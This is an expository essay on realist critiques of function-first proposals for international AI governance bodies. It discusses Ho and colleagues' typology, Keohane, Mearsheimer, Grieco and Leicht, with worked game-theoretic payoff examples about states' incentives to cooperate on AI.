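# Realist Critiques of Function-First Design of International AI Institutions

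## How institutions are designed from functions, and what realists object to

Since the late 2010s, governments, companies and researchers have proposed dozens of new international bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI), including expert panels, standard-setters, inspectorates and joint laboratories. Many of these proposals use function-first design, in which the proposer lists the tasks that governing AI requires, such as assessing risks or checking that developers keep to agreed rules, and then matches a body to each task. This method usually produces a functional typology, a classification of possible institutions by the tasks they would perform.

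Some of the sharpest doubts about the method come from realism, the family of theories in which power and security competition among states explain most of international politics, including what institutions can do. Realists can accept that the tasks are worth doing, but they deny that a task's worth reveals much about whether states will let a body perform it, or on whose terms. The dispute matters in practice because a handful of firms in the United States, China and Europe do most AI development, while its effects reach everywhere. International organizations are already active in AI governance. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe count of 166 initiatives that they launched between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. Most of these were soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and recommendations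 without binding force.

### From a cross-border harm to a proposed body

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, argued that national AI rules tend to conflict, and that domestic regulators have limited ability and will to control the effects of their rules abroad. They concluded that coordination should extend as far as these spillovers do. They therefore proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, a forum that would also set standards, though they allowed that an existing body might do the job as well.

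*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the method more fully. Its eleven co-authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The lead author's summary, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), reduces the procedure to three questions: which benefits and risks need international management, which functions they require, and which organizations can best provide those functions. In practice, a search for precedents comes before the last question.

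For example, suppose a malicious group uses an AI system to design a dangerous chemical. People in one country can use a system built in a second to attack a third, so a state that regulates only its own developers is still exposed to systems built elsewhere. An international institution would therefore need to set common safety standards, help countries that lack the means to apply them, and perhaps check compliance. Ho and colleagues use the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a precedent. It sets standards for air travel, and states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without its certification. They propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization, whose members might similarly refuse AI imports from countries it had not certified.

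Ho and colleagues list eight functions. Four concern research and the spread of technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data, and models. Ho and colleagues group most of these functions into four idealized bodies.

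| Proposed body | Functions | Precedents | Difficulties that Ho and colleagues concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart | Thin research base; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, support implementation, possibly monitor compliance | ICAO; the Financial Action Task Force; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Getting states to take part; keeping pace with the technology; deciding which systems to cover |
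| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire frontier AI and distribute access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spread of technology with military uses; weak infrastructure and training in recipient countries |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct safety research at large scale | CERN in particle physics; ITER in fusion | Access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from the companies |

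Ho and colleagues also mark whether each of the eight functions serves each of four objectives. The objective that matters most to a realist is managing geopolitical risk. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs get a plain yes for it. Developing and distributing AI get a maybe, and consensus-building, standards, implementation support and safety research get a no. On this accounting, the tasks that look easiest to start have no direct bearing on rivalry between states. The only existing effort to control inputs that Ho and colleagues could list in 2023 was the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China. An institution that included China would be rather different from this coalition acting against it.

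Another typology, in *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models: scientific consensus-building; political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation; enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilization and emergency response; international joint research; and distribution of benefits or access. Proposals for the enforcement model, many of them some version of an "IAEA for AI", are especially common. Maas and Villalobos also caution, as realists might, that proposals modeled on organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how far global governance has since changed. States now often prefer to extend existing norms and institutions to new problems, and the United States has been moving from treaties toward non-binding agreements.

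### Why self-interested states might want institutions

A list of tasks for an institution is of little use unless states have a reason to want institutions. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) gives the classic account of that reason in its functional theory of international regimes, meaning the rules and shared expectations that govern some area of relations between states. Keohane accepts the realist premises that states pursue their own interests and that no world government stands over them. States with a common interest can still fail to cooperate, because bargaining takes time and resources and each state is unsure what the others are doing. Even purely self-interested states may therefore want institutions, which supply information and lower transaction costs, the costs of reaching and running an agreement as distinct from those of doing what it provides for.

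A simple calculation shows how much the information can matter. Suppose two states agree to limit some dangerous kind of AI training. Each gets 3 a year while both comply and 1 a year once the agreement has collapsed, while a state that cheats on a compliant partner gets 5. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. If the victim discovers the cheating after one year and never cooperates again, complying is the better choice as long as δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If discovery takes two years, the cheater gets 5 twice and the threshold rises to the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. A monitoring body can therefore sustain an agreement between states that would otherwise be too impatient to keep it, just by shortening the delay and without punishing anyone. Faster discovery may not be enough if the gain from cheating is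 large. If a cheater gets 21 instead of 5, the threshold is 0.9 even when discovery takes only one year.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, use that threshold as their measure of an enforcement problem. Their question is why institutions differ so much from one another, and they single out five design features:

- membership: who belongs;
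- scope: which issues the institution covers;
- centralization: whether a single body gathers information, runs negotiations or helps with enforcement;
- control: how members take decisions, above all through votes and vetoes;
- flexibility: how the rules adjust to new circumstances.

They trace these features to the structure of the problem: how tempting it is to cheat, how far states disagree over which agreement to choose, how many states matter and how unequal they are, and whether states are uncertain about one another's behavior, one another's preferences, or the state of the world. Snidal later joined Ho and colleagues as a co-author, so this theory and the AI typologies are closely linked.

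The framework was not written with AI in mind, but it is easy enough to apply to, for example, a body that would check whether developers of frontier AI had run agreed safety tests.

Governments cannot see into one another's data centers. This uncertainty about behavior favors centralization, so the body gets its own inspectors. No one knows what next year's models will be able to do. This uncertainty about the state of the world favors flexibility, so the testing rules lapse after a few years unless members renew them. It also makes states want more control, so they keep vetoes over new rules. Few states host frontier developers, while many more are affected by their products. When contributions are this unequal, control tends to be unequal too, so the frontier states get permanent seats or weighted votes. The rules weigh most on states that must delay or give up their own projects. Here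 the framework favors widening the agreement's scope to include a benefit that offsets the burden, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb. Access to other countries' AI systems or computing power would be the obvious equivalent.

The framework's conjectures conflict over membership. One holds that a strong temptation to cheat calls for few members, while another holds that a dispute over costs calls for many. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) admit in the closing article of their *Rational Design* project that the framework has no rule for choosing between them. The project's case studies help a little. All three that bore on the small-membership conjecture went against it, and the reason in one of them also applies to AI. If German factories pollute a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an institution that excludes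 Germany is useless. A testing regime that excluded a leading AI state would have the same flaw. Membership should therefore be wide, and the resulting institution looks much like the IAEA, with central inspectors, a board that includes the technically advanced states, and technology in exchange for restraint.

Eight case studies give this kind of derivation respectable support. Koremenos and colleagues count nearly 70 percent of the findings as strongly favorable to their conjectures and about 11 percent as strongly unfavorable. But they deliberately did not test the conjectures against realist ones, and they concede that their framework needs a fuller analysis of power. The cases therefore show that problem structure and institutional design often go together, but not that power explains the pattern less well than problem structure does.

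This approach also assumes that states value the future enough for cooperation to be possible. Koremenos and colleagues defend the assumption as a fair description of an interdependent world, and set aside crises in which immediate incentives far outweigh longer-term ones. The assumption is surely reasonable for much of trade or aviation, but for AI it is close to what is in dispute. If a government believes that the first country to reach some level of capability will keep its lead for good, it will see an enormous gain from cheating and give little weight to the chance that others might retaliate later.

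### Needing a task and getting someone to perform it

A separate objection, which non-realists can also make, concerns method. Pierson (2000) argued in *The Limits of Design* that political scientists tend to fall back on functional accounts, which explain an institution's existence by its effects. Because an effect comes after its cause, such an account must also identify an actor who foresaw the effect, wanted it, and had the means to bring it about. Otherwise the need for a monitoring body does not explain why one exists, since many needs go unmet. Keohane had already seen this gap. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982), an earlier article, used the language of supply and demand to separate what makes states want regimes from what makes regimes easy to supply. The functional typologies of AI governance deal almost entirely with demand.

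The complaint also appears in work on actual institutions. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, finds functional explanations for the spread of these loose groupings of states, such as the G20, "weak and incomplete", while granting that they are intuitively appealing. On such explanations, informal organizations spread because globalization brought new problems that formal treaties handle badly.

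Defenders of function-first design can reply that a typology is a prescription rather than a prediction, so it is not wrong just because nobody has yet funded the institutions it proposes. Ho and colleagues do not claim that states will build their four bodies, that their list of functions is complete, or that their grouping is the best one. Koremenos and colleagues, whose main aim is explanation, also think their approach can serve as a foundation for policy advice.

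This seems right as an answer to Pierson, whose target is explanation, but it is a weaker answer to Alexander Wendt, who wrote the outside commentary on the rational design project. Wendt (2001) points out in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* that explaining institutions is about the past, while making them is about the future and involves a choice of values. A designer therefore needs to know which institutions are effective and which ends are worth pursuing, and the project supplied neither kind of knowledge. Prescribing institutions rather than predicting them still requires knowing which are effective. Someone who recommends an ICAO for AI must think that it would work, and so must think that whatever led states to accept ICAO holds for AI too, or that something else would take its place. Ho also warns that analogies with aviation, particle physics and nuclear technology are only a start,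 because the technologies will differ.

The rational design framework contains a stricter test, which is easy to skip when listing functions. An institution has to be incentive compatible, meaning that the states expected to keep it going have reasons of their own to do so. If it relies on sanctions, for example, the members who must impose them have to gain by imposing them. The ban on uncertified AI imports could be useful and still fail this test, if a country that depends on a powerful neighbor's AI systems would not cut itself off from them when the inspectors reported a violation. A proposal to build the body has to address whether the country would do so, even though a typology can leave that question open.

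Ho and colleagues do consider politics. They write that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states unwilling to regulate it, and that this pressure may grow as the technology advances. States may stay out of an arms-control agreement for fear that others will cheat in secret, or that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary. Ho and colleagues consider negotiations over verification, which means checking whether parties do what they promised, always fraught. Those negotiations were hard for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention. They think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they add that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, and that a regime for smaller-scale rivalries may be feasible. They have doubts even about the Commission on Frontier AI, the least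 demanding of the four bodies. If it followed the IPCC's model, governments would nominate its experts, and AI has no discipline as robust as climate science to shield those experts from their governments' interests.

Ho and colleagues differ from the realists mostly in where politics enters the analysis. They first derive an institution from its functions, then treat participation as a challenge for it to overcome, with technical assistance, access to AI or trade restrictions as inducements. A realist would start with the states that have to take part and ask which institutions, if any, they would accept. That might rule out some functions before anyone had looked for a precedent.

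### Realism as a rival explanation

International relations scholars have long treated the two starting points as competing theories. Tallberg and colleagues set them out side by side as ways to explain AI governance. In the functional account, states create organizations to overcome obstacles such as poor information, doubtful commitments and transaction costs, and the design reflects the problem. In the power-based account, which they associate with realism, the major states and the differences in capability between them do the explaining. The older version treats international organizations as mere reflections of underlying power. Later versions allow institutions real effects but argue that powerful states shape the rules toward the outcomes they prefer, or steer organizations informally. (Tallberg and colleagues discuss a third family, which stresses ideas and norms.)

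Someone applying a functional theory to AI would study how interests line up and where cooperation could make everyone better off. Someone with a power-based theory would look instead at the military AI programs of the United States and China, and at the European Union's attempt to use the size of its market to make its AI law a global standard.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue against the older realism, in which institutions are, in their words, "little more than ciphers for state power". States spend years fighting over the design of institutions, and would hardly bother if design made no difference. Institutions also outlast the balance of power that produced them. Germany and Japan, for example, still lack permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council because of a decision taken in 1944–45. This example shows that institutions do more than reflect present power, but it also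 supports the realists, since the winners of a war wrote their advantage into the rules and have kept it there for generations.

Little of this argument has concerned AI directly. In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues described scholarship on global AI governance as mainly descriptive or policy-oriented, with few attempts at explanation. The same year, Maas and Villalobos reviewed the proposals model by model and found few in-depth critiques of the norm-setting bodies. Anyone making a realist case against the AI typologies at that time had to rely largely on general theory, much of it about trade, alliances and nuclear weapons. The strength of that case depends on how closely AI resembles those subjects, which is disputed.

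Realists make three main arguments against function-first design. First, the leading states see AI as a source of power and judge any institution by relative gains, meaning what each gets compared with its rival, so they will block or weaken a body that threatens their position, however useful its function. Second, even when every state would gain from cooperation, many different agreements could bring that gain (economists call the set of efficient ones the Pareto frontier), and the states that would lose least by walking away will have the most say over which one prevails. Third, without enforcement power, the ability to leave a state worse off for breaking a rule than for following it, rules bind strong states only where depth of cooperation is slight, meaning the rules require little that those states would not have done anyway.

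## The objection from great-power interests

Realists doubted international institutions long before anyone proposed one for AI. After the Cold War, Western governments planned to extend NATO and other European bodies eastward because they believed that institutions promote peace. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, found little support for that belief in theory or history. He argued that institutions basically reflect the distribution of power among states and "matter only on the margins".

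### Why institutions would mirror power

Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions. States have no government above them, each has some ability to attack the others, and none can be certain of another's intentions. All of them want to survive, and they think strategically about how. No single assumption makes states aggressive, since survival is a defensive aim, but together they give every state reason to fear the others, to rely on itself, and to want more power than its rivals have.

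States still cooperate in such a world. They form alliances, and even rivals can strike deals if the terms roughly match the distribution of power and ease the fear of cheating. Mearsheimer's example is the superpowers' arms control agreements during the Cold War. Institutions also reflect the distribution of power, because the strongest states create and shape them to keep or increase their share of world power. Mearsheimer sees NATO, for instance, as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. It helped to prevent a third world war, but he credits the balance between the two superpowers with keeping the peace.

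The rules of a body that tested frontier AI models would presumably also reflect the balance of power between the United States and China at the time of signing, and would last only as long as that balance did. For uncertain technologies, the rational design framework recommends rules that expire unless renewed. To a realist, each renewal gives whichever state has gained power a chance to demand better terms.

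Mearsheimer claims both that institutions have no independent effect on what states do and that powerful states build them to keep or increase their power. These claims are hard to reconcile, for the reason Koremenos and colleagues gave against the older realism. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) made a similar point by asking why policymakers keep expanding organizations that supposedly do so little. Mearsheimer had attributed this expansion to an American ideological hostility to realism, which Keohane and Martin thought hard to reconcile with the dominance of realist ideas in policy discussions. Ruggie (1995) added that American leaders after the Second World War pursued their own institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification over realist opposition. This shows that officials believed in institutions, which is some evidence,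 though not very strong, that institutions work.

The historical cases are also less one-sided than Mearsheimer suggests. He discusses two that institutionalists had studied. In the first, the International Energy Agency failed so badly in the 1979 oil crisis that Keohane called its actions a fiasco. In the second, Britain persuaded its European partners to keep sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War by making concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer replies that Britain could have struck the same bargain without the Community, and that fear of cheating was not an obstacle. The Community did make the bargain somewhat easier to reach, which is part of the purpose of institutions in Keohane's theory, though both of Mearsheimer's points may be right.

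Later realists accept that institutions have some effect but expect the strongest members to steer it. This position is easier to defend than earlier realism, and it still poses a problem for function-first design. A proposer could identify the right functions and still have no way to know which of them the United States and China would let any institution perform.

### Refusing a deal that would help

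Keohane's theory treats cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. In the earlier example of a limit on AI training, both states gained equally from complying. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, asked what happens when the gains are unequal. On Grieco's account, a state will refuse an agreement, leave it, or sharply limit its commitment if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even when its own gain is large. Its security depends on its capabilities relative to theirs, so an agreement that makes it richer can still make it less safe.

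Grieco expressed this as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap.

Suppose an agreement on AI is worth 4 to state A and 6 to state B, and A subtracts k times the gap of 2 from its own gain. If k is 1, A values the agreement at 4 − 1 × 2 = 2 and accepts. If k is 3, A values it at 4 − 3 × 2 = −2 and refuses, giving up a gain of 4. A refuses whenever k is above 2, even if it is certain that B will keep every promise, so better monitoring would not help. Mearsheimer makes the same point against Keohane, arguing that solving the problem of cheating still leaves one state with larger gains, which it could turn into military advantage.

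Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the realist premises but found faults in Grieco's formula. When k is low, the formula allows deals that Grieco's verbal argument rules out. Under that argument, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should refuse, but at k = 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. Grieco also leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that an ally gains far more from their alliance, and still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

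For AI, the missing baseline is probably the more important fault. If A expects an unregulated race to leave it at −5, it does better by accepting a deal that it values at −2. Many proposals for AI institutions rest on the claim that such a race endangers everyone in it. So a realist who says that relative gains will block agreement also has to say how bad the race would be.

The formula also helps the defenders of institutions. If A and B could split the ten units evenly, the gap would vanish and each would value the deal at 5, however large k was. Concern about relative gains therefore blocks only agreements whose unequal benefits the parties cannot even out or compensate for. Many AI agreements may be of this kind. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, could preserve the leader's advantage or give the follower time to catch up, and it is hard to think of one that both would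 regard as neutral. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, complains for a similar reason that the contrast between absolute and relative gains is more confusing than helpful. When two states divide something that both want, as India and China do, more for one is less for the other.

Mearsheimer cites three studies that found governments do reason this way, even among allies. Stephen Krasner found that states cooperating on international communications worried a lot about who gained more and hardly at all about cheating. Grieco's work on American and European trade barriers reached similar conclusions, as did Michael Mastanduno's on American policy toward Japan over a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. But Mearsheimer concedes that the United States had little to fear militarily from these partners. Governments may have cared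 about relative gains for commercial reasons, such as wanting their own firms to win. The studies are good evidence that states care about relative gains, but weaker evidence that they do so because they fear for their survival.

Both motives apply to AI, because the same systems can be commercial products and military tools. Mearsheimer argued that economics and security can't be neatly separated, since military power depends on the size of the economy behind it. With AI, the connection may be much more direct.

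### The incentives of the AI powers

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (around 2025), Leicht examined the interests of the states whose consent a serious agreement would need. Leicht found that no large AI power had a meaningful incentive to advance a solution the other main parties could accept, but does not present the argument as realist.

Most international AI agreements would achieve little without the United States, which hosts most frontier developers and controls a major part of the supply chain for computing power. But the United States needs little from other countries on AI governance. It could usually use domestic institutions to change how American companies build or deploy AI, and it has no regulatory standard of its own to export. It mostly wants other things from foreign governments, such as manufacturing, military bases and intelligence.

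Leicht argues that China could not lead an effort of its own because the United States would not join and would be suspicious of any country that did. Countries that depend on American chips and models would be reluctant to risk that suspicion. Both powers have also begun to guard their leading models as strategic assets, which makes it politically harder to let anyone inspect them.

Leicht has little hope for middle powers either. Their governments know less about AI than the two governments they would be trying to constrain, and have little to bargain with. Washington or Beijing might also see a middle-power proposal as an attempt to catch up. Leicht's example is the British series of AI safety summits, which lost its focus as more governments began to care about AI, until France dropped the safety agenda altogether.

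The argument about the United States seems slightly hasty. Domestic law can restrain American companies, but it gives little protection against the cross-border misuse on which Ho and colleagues based their institutions. The United States has other means, such as denying chips to rivals or pressing allies one at a time, and these may work well enough that it prefers them to a treaty. But Leicht's analysis gives more reason to think that the United States does not currently want an agreement than that it has nothing to gain from one.

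Leicht argues more broadly that many advocates, particularly those concerned with AI safety, mistake a conflict of interests for a coordination problem. They assume that states have complicated preferences which some well-designed arrangement could satisfy, so they keep looking for one. Leicht thinks there may be no such arrangement, because at least one necessary party would always do better by staying out or acting without the others, which bargaining theory calls its outside option. If so, a better-designed institution would not solve the problem.

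One of Leicht's obstacles is not about power: governments disagree over how much AI matters. When the United States announced a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected governments to fight hard over their placing, with India resisting the second tier and the European Union objecting to the division of its members between tiers. The muted response suggested to Leicht that their diplomats had not grasped what was at stake. This is not conclusive, since governments sometimes complain in private. If Leicht is right, however, Grieco's formula explains little about those governments, which failed to bargain because they were paying too little attention to notice a gap that they might have feared.

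The time a treaty takes to negotiate is another obstacle. The EU began its AI Act as technical legislation on a marginal subject. As AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over the negotiations, reopened questions the specialists had settled, and nearly caused the law to fail. Leicht expects the same to happen to any treaty still being negotiated when governments change how they see AI.

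This could also be an argument for starting early. If governments will become more protective of AI as they come to understand it, then k is lower now than it will be later, and some bodies may be easier to set up now. Leicht's answer, in effect, is that states would abandon such a body once they understood what they had agreed to. That is likely for a body that limits what they may build, but less obvious for one that only publishes assessments, because a state gains little by leaving it.

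### Before or after the crisis

Leicht therefore expects nearly all meaningful governance to be *a posteriori*, a reaction to some event that has suddenly brought states' interests into line. Terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen, for instance, or an arms race might become too expensive for the countries leading it. Most proposals instead concern what Leicht calls *a priori* governance, the institutions and treaties that states would create before they develop and deploy powerful AI. Leaders reacting to such an event would make narrow agreements in a hurry, so Leicht recommends drafting proposals in advance.

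One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. For years, the victors of the First World War had good reason to end their naval race, but they did so only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Another is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program, which China and Russia supported and Iran mostly obeyed, though it did not last. Leicht also cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because it came out of a similar rush and its negotiators pushed expert advice aside in favor of punishing Germany.

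The Iranian case does not fit the contrast neatly. The 2015 deal was a reaction to one country's program, but it relied on inspections by the IAEA, which states had founded in 1957. If states had waited for the Iranian crisis to build the agency, the negotiators would have had much less to work with. A binding agreement may require a crisis, but it may be better to start some of the work it depends on earlier.

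Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reached a similar view in 2026. Its analysis describes a deadlock in which the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through treaties and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. Both hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, will give the winner an advantage no rival could match. Many other countries want access to the technology more than they want strict rules for it. Chatham House therefore expects durable governance to come only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. It cites Leicht and makes several of the same arguments, so its support is not entirely independent.

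Chatham House also considers private companies, which theories of great-power rivalry tend to neglect. Outside China's state-directed laboratories, companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, and their resources far exceed those of their regulators. Industry estimates put the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026, whereas the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The usual realist answer, which Lieshout takes from Kenneth Waltz, is that when matters become serious enough, states remake the rules by which everyone else operates. That may well be true of AI, but until it happens, a government could sign an agreement and still lack the expertise or legal authority to make its own companies comply.

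Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, start from similar facts but are less pessimistic. They distinguish two kinds of cooperation problem. First-order problems come from the lack of a common government, which leaves states unsure of one another's intentions and of whether anyone will enforce an agreement. These problems are acute for AI because states see it as a source of economic and military advantage. Second-order problems come from existing institutions, which now have more members, more complex tasks and overlapping mandates. For example, several standards bodies work on AI, so companies can choose the one they prefer.

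Roberts and colleagues use this to argue against an "IAEA for AI", which would need unprecedented powers over an ill-defined field. They also doubt the smaller proposals. States gave the IAEA substantive powers when they broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone's existence, and the IPCC grew out of decades of scientific cooperation. In 2024, AI had neither that kind of agreement nor that history of cooperation. Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen the existing regime complex, the loose collection of institutions that already work on AI, with better coordination and a shared source of expertise. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, might provide that expertise for a time.

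Roberts and colleagues take climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, governments, cities and companies turned to many smaller measures. Roberts and colleagues admit that AI involves more competition between states. The difference is large, because a rival might use better AI against a country, which is seldom a concern with cleaner power stations. Still, their proposal does not need the United States and China to agree on anything large, so deadlock between them is a less serious objection to it than to a proposal for a new inspectorate.

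### When a rival's gain is dangerous

Grieco's formula does not explain why k should be large. Powell (1991) used a simple game-theoretic model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* to trace concern for relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. The most important constraint is how much a state would lose by using force. A state must worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival would lose little by going to war, but it can take its own gain and ignore the rival's if war would be too damaging to be worth starting.

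One can put the idea roughly in Grieco's terms, although Powell's own model is different. Here k is the added risk of defeat by the rival from each unit of gap, multiplied by the loss A would suffer if defeated. If that loss is 30 and each unit of gap adds 10 percentage points to the risk, k is 3 and A refuses the deal worth 4 to itself and 6 to B. If strong defenses cut the added risk to 3 points, k is 0.9, and A values the same deal at 2.2 and accepts.

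Mearsheimer objects that offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart, and that the superpowers competed intensely even though nuclear weapons mainly defend when each side can destroy the other. If leads in AI convert quickly into military advantage, Powell's reply predicts the behavior realists expect, so it no longer counts against them. But realists would need to show that a lead in AI lets a country attack its rival without suffering devastating retaliation. A country with better models might build better drones or break into more networks and still be unable to do this against a nuclear-armed rival. War between them would then remain very destructive, and k could stay moderate. A lead that let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces could remove the threat of retaliation and raise k.

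The answer also depends on the function. Sharing a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, could give a rival usable military capability. A shared test for whether models help amateurs make chemical weapons would give a rival much less. Powell's argument is most useful to defenders of institutions when they consider each function separately, because fast conversion to military use would make some functions dangerous to share and leave others nearly harmless.

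Duncan Snidal replied, also in 1991, that when there are many states of roughly equal power, each can protect itself through coalitions and so worries less about any one partner's gains. Suppose state A can make one deal with B and another with C, each of which gives A 4 and its partner 6. B and C also have a deal that gives each of them 5. If A makes both deals, it gets 8 and the others get 11 each, a gap of 3. If A refuses both because they are unequal, it gets nothing and the others still get 5 each, so the gap grows to 5. If B were the only other state, A could avoid a gap by refusing.

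Snidal concedes, however, that relative gains matter when there are two players, or a few very unequal ones. Chatham House puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else in AI, so his argument gives neither much reason to worry less about the other's gains. Mearsheimer also notes that systems of many equal great powers have been rare, and that Snidal's model assumes partners share gains equally, which removes much of the problem it is meant to study. Fast conversion would weaken Snidal's reply further, because a coalition takes time and might form too late. His logic seems more persuasive for middle powers. Canada, Japan and France, for example, have little reason to refuse joint AI research just because one of them might gain slightly more than the others, and they have good reason to fear being left out.

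Charles Glaser's reply, *Realists as Optimists*, accepts realism but disputes its pessimism. The article, which appeared in the same 1994/95 issue of *International Security* as Mearsheimer's, argues that a state seeking its own safety will sometimes do best to cooperate, including through arms control. Glaser later listed it among the statements of defensive realism, the branch of the theory in which states mainly seek security. A state that declines an agreement for fear of cheating still faces the arms race that follows. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, describes one way such races get worse: arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for the weapons, which in turn threatens its neighbors.

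Suppose an arms race would do a state 10 units of harm and being cheated would do it 50. If an agreement that both sides keep does it no harm, the state should sign as long as it puts the chance of cheating below 20 percent. If AI leads convert quickly into military power, so that being cheated would do 200 units of harm, the state should sign only if that chance is below 5 percent. But fast conversion also makes the race more dangerous, since the state might lose it. If the race would now do 40 units of harm, the threshold returns to 20 percent. Glaser's argument therefore still holds when conversion is fast, but it no longer yields a general recommendation. Whether a state should sign depends on whether a secret violation is more dangerous than an open race, and on how soon the other side would discover the violation.

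The realist view of an AI agreement also depends on what the rival wants. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) gives deterrence as the standard policy toward a greedy state. An insecure state is harder to deal with, because measures that make one side safer can frighten the other into arming. American officials who think China is racing to dominate and those who think it is racing out of fear can therefore draw different conclusions about an AI agreement from the same theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often use arms control talks to advance competitive aims, so a state willing to negotiate an AI treaty could still be using it to hold a rival back.

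Powell, Snidal and Glaser all assume that states must look after themselves. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, denied that this follows from the lack of a world government. In Wendt's view, self-help and power politics come from how states have treated one another, and different conduct could have produced different expectations. If so, a government that treats rivalry as inevitable helps to keep it going. Roberts and colleagues describe something like this in AI. Fear of Chinese gains led the United States to restrict chip exports, and a Chinese delegate then told the UN Security Council that the restrictions undermined cooperation on AI. Some industry figures have also used talk of an arms race to ask for more funding and less regulation.

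Fast conversion would not refute Wendt, because capability alone does not determine how threatening a lead is. Washington would presumably worry far less about a British lead in AI than about a Chinese lead of the same size. But friendly expectations take a long time to build, and Mearsheimer would add that a state's intentions can change overnight while its weapons remain. France and Germany needed decades to stop regarding each other as likely enemies. A government that believes the AI race will be over in a few years is unlikely to stake its security on a similar change in relations with its main rival.

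## The objection from conflict over who gains

France and Germany stopped fearing each other decades ago, yet they still haggle over budgets, votes and rules in the European Union. This is distributional conflict, or disagreement over how to divide the benefits and burdens of an agreement that would leave both sides better off. Concern about relative gains can lead a state to refuse a deal altogether, whereas in a distributional conflict both states want a deal but each holds out for the version it prefers.

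### Choosing among good agreements

Keohane's theory explains why self-interested states would want to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient agreements. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), asked which point on the frontier they would choose. He studied broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). He found that the main problem was disagreement over which efficient arrangement to adopt, rather than failure to reach one, and that states' interests and relative power explained the results.

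Suppose countries A and B each have a safety test for AI models. Both want a common test, so that developers need to pass only one, but each would prefer to use its own.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | A gets 6, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| A uses B's test | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 6 |

Once both countries use A's test, B has no reason to cheat, because going back to its own test would cut its payoff from 4 to 2. The arrangement therefore needs no inspectors or penalties. But the same is true of B's test, and better information about each other's behavior will not help them choose between the tests.

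A powerful country can get its own test adopted without making a threat. If A's home market is so large that A gets 5 from using its own test even when B does not, A will refuse B's test, which is worth only 4 to it. B can then adopt A's test and get 4, or keep its own and get 2. A compromise test would be fairer than A's, but if it suited neither country's developers, it might be worth only 4.5 to each, which is less in total.

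The communications cases followed a similar pattern. States formed no regime for broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was unequal and they disagreed about basic principles. They did form regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the division alone. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, however powerful the country that owns either one. Even in these regimes, the rules changed as national power changed.

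For AI, this suggests asking whether a leading state can get what it wants alone. A country that controls the supply of advanced chips can decide alone who gets them, so it has little need for an institution to allocate them. A shared standard for identifying AI agents is more like the radio spectrum, because it is useless unless other countries adopt it.

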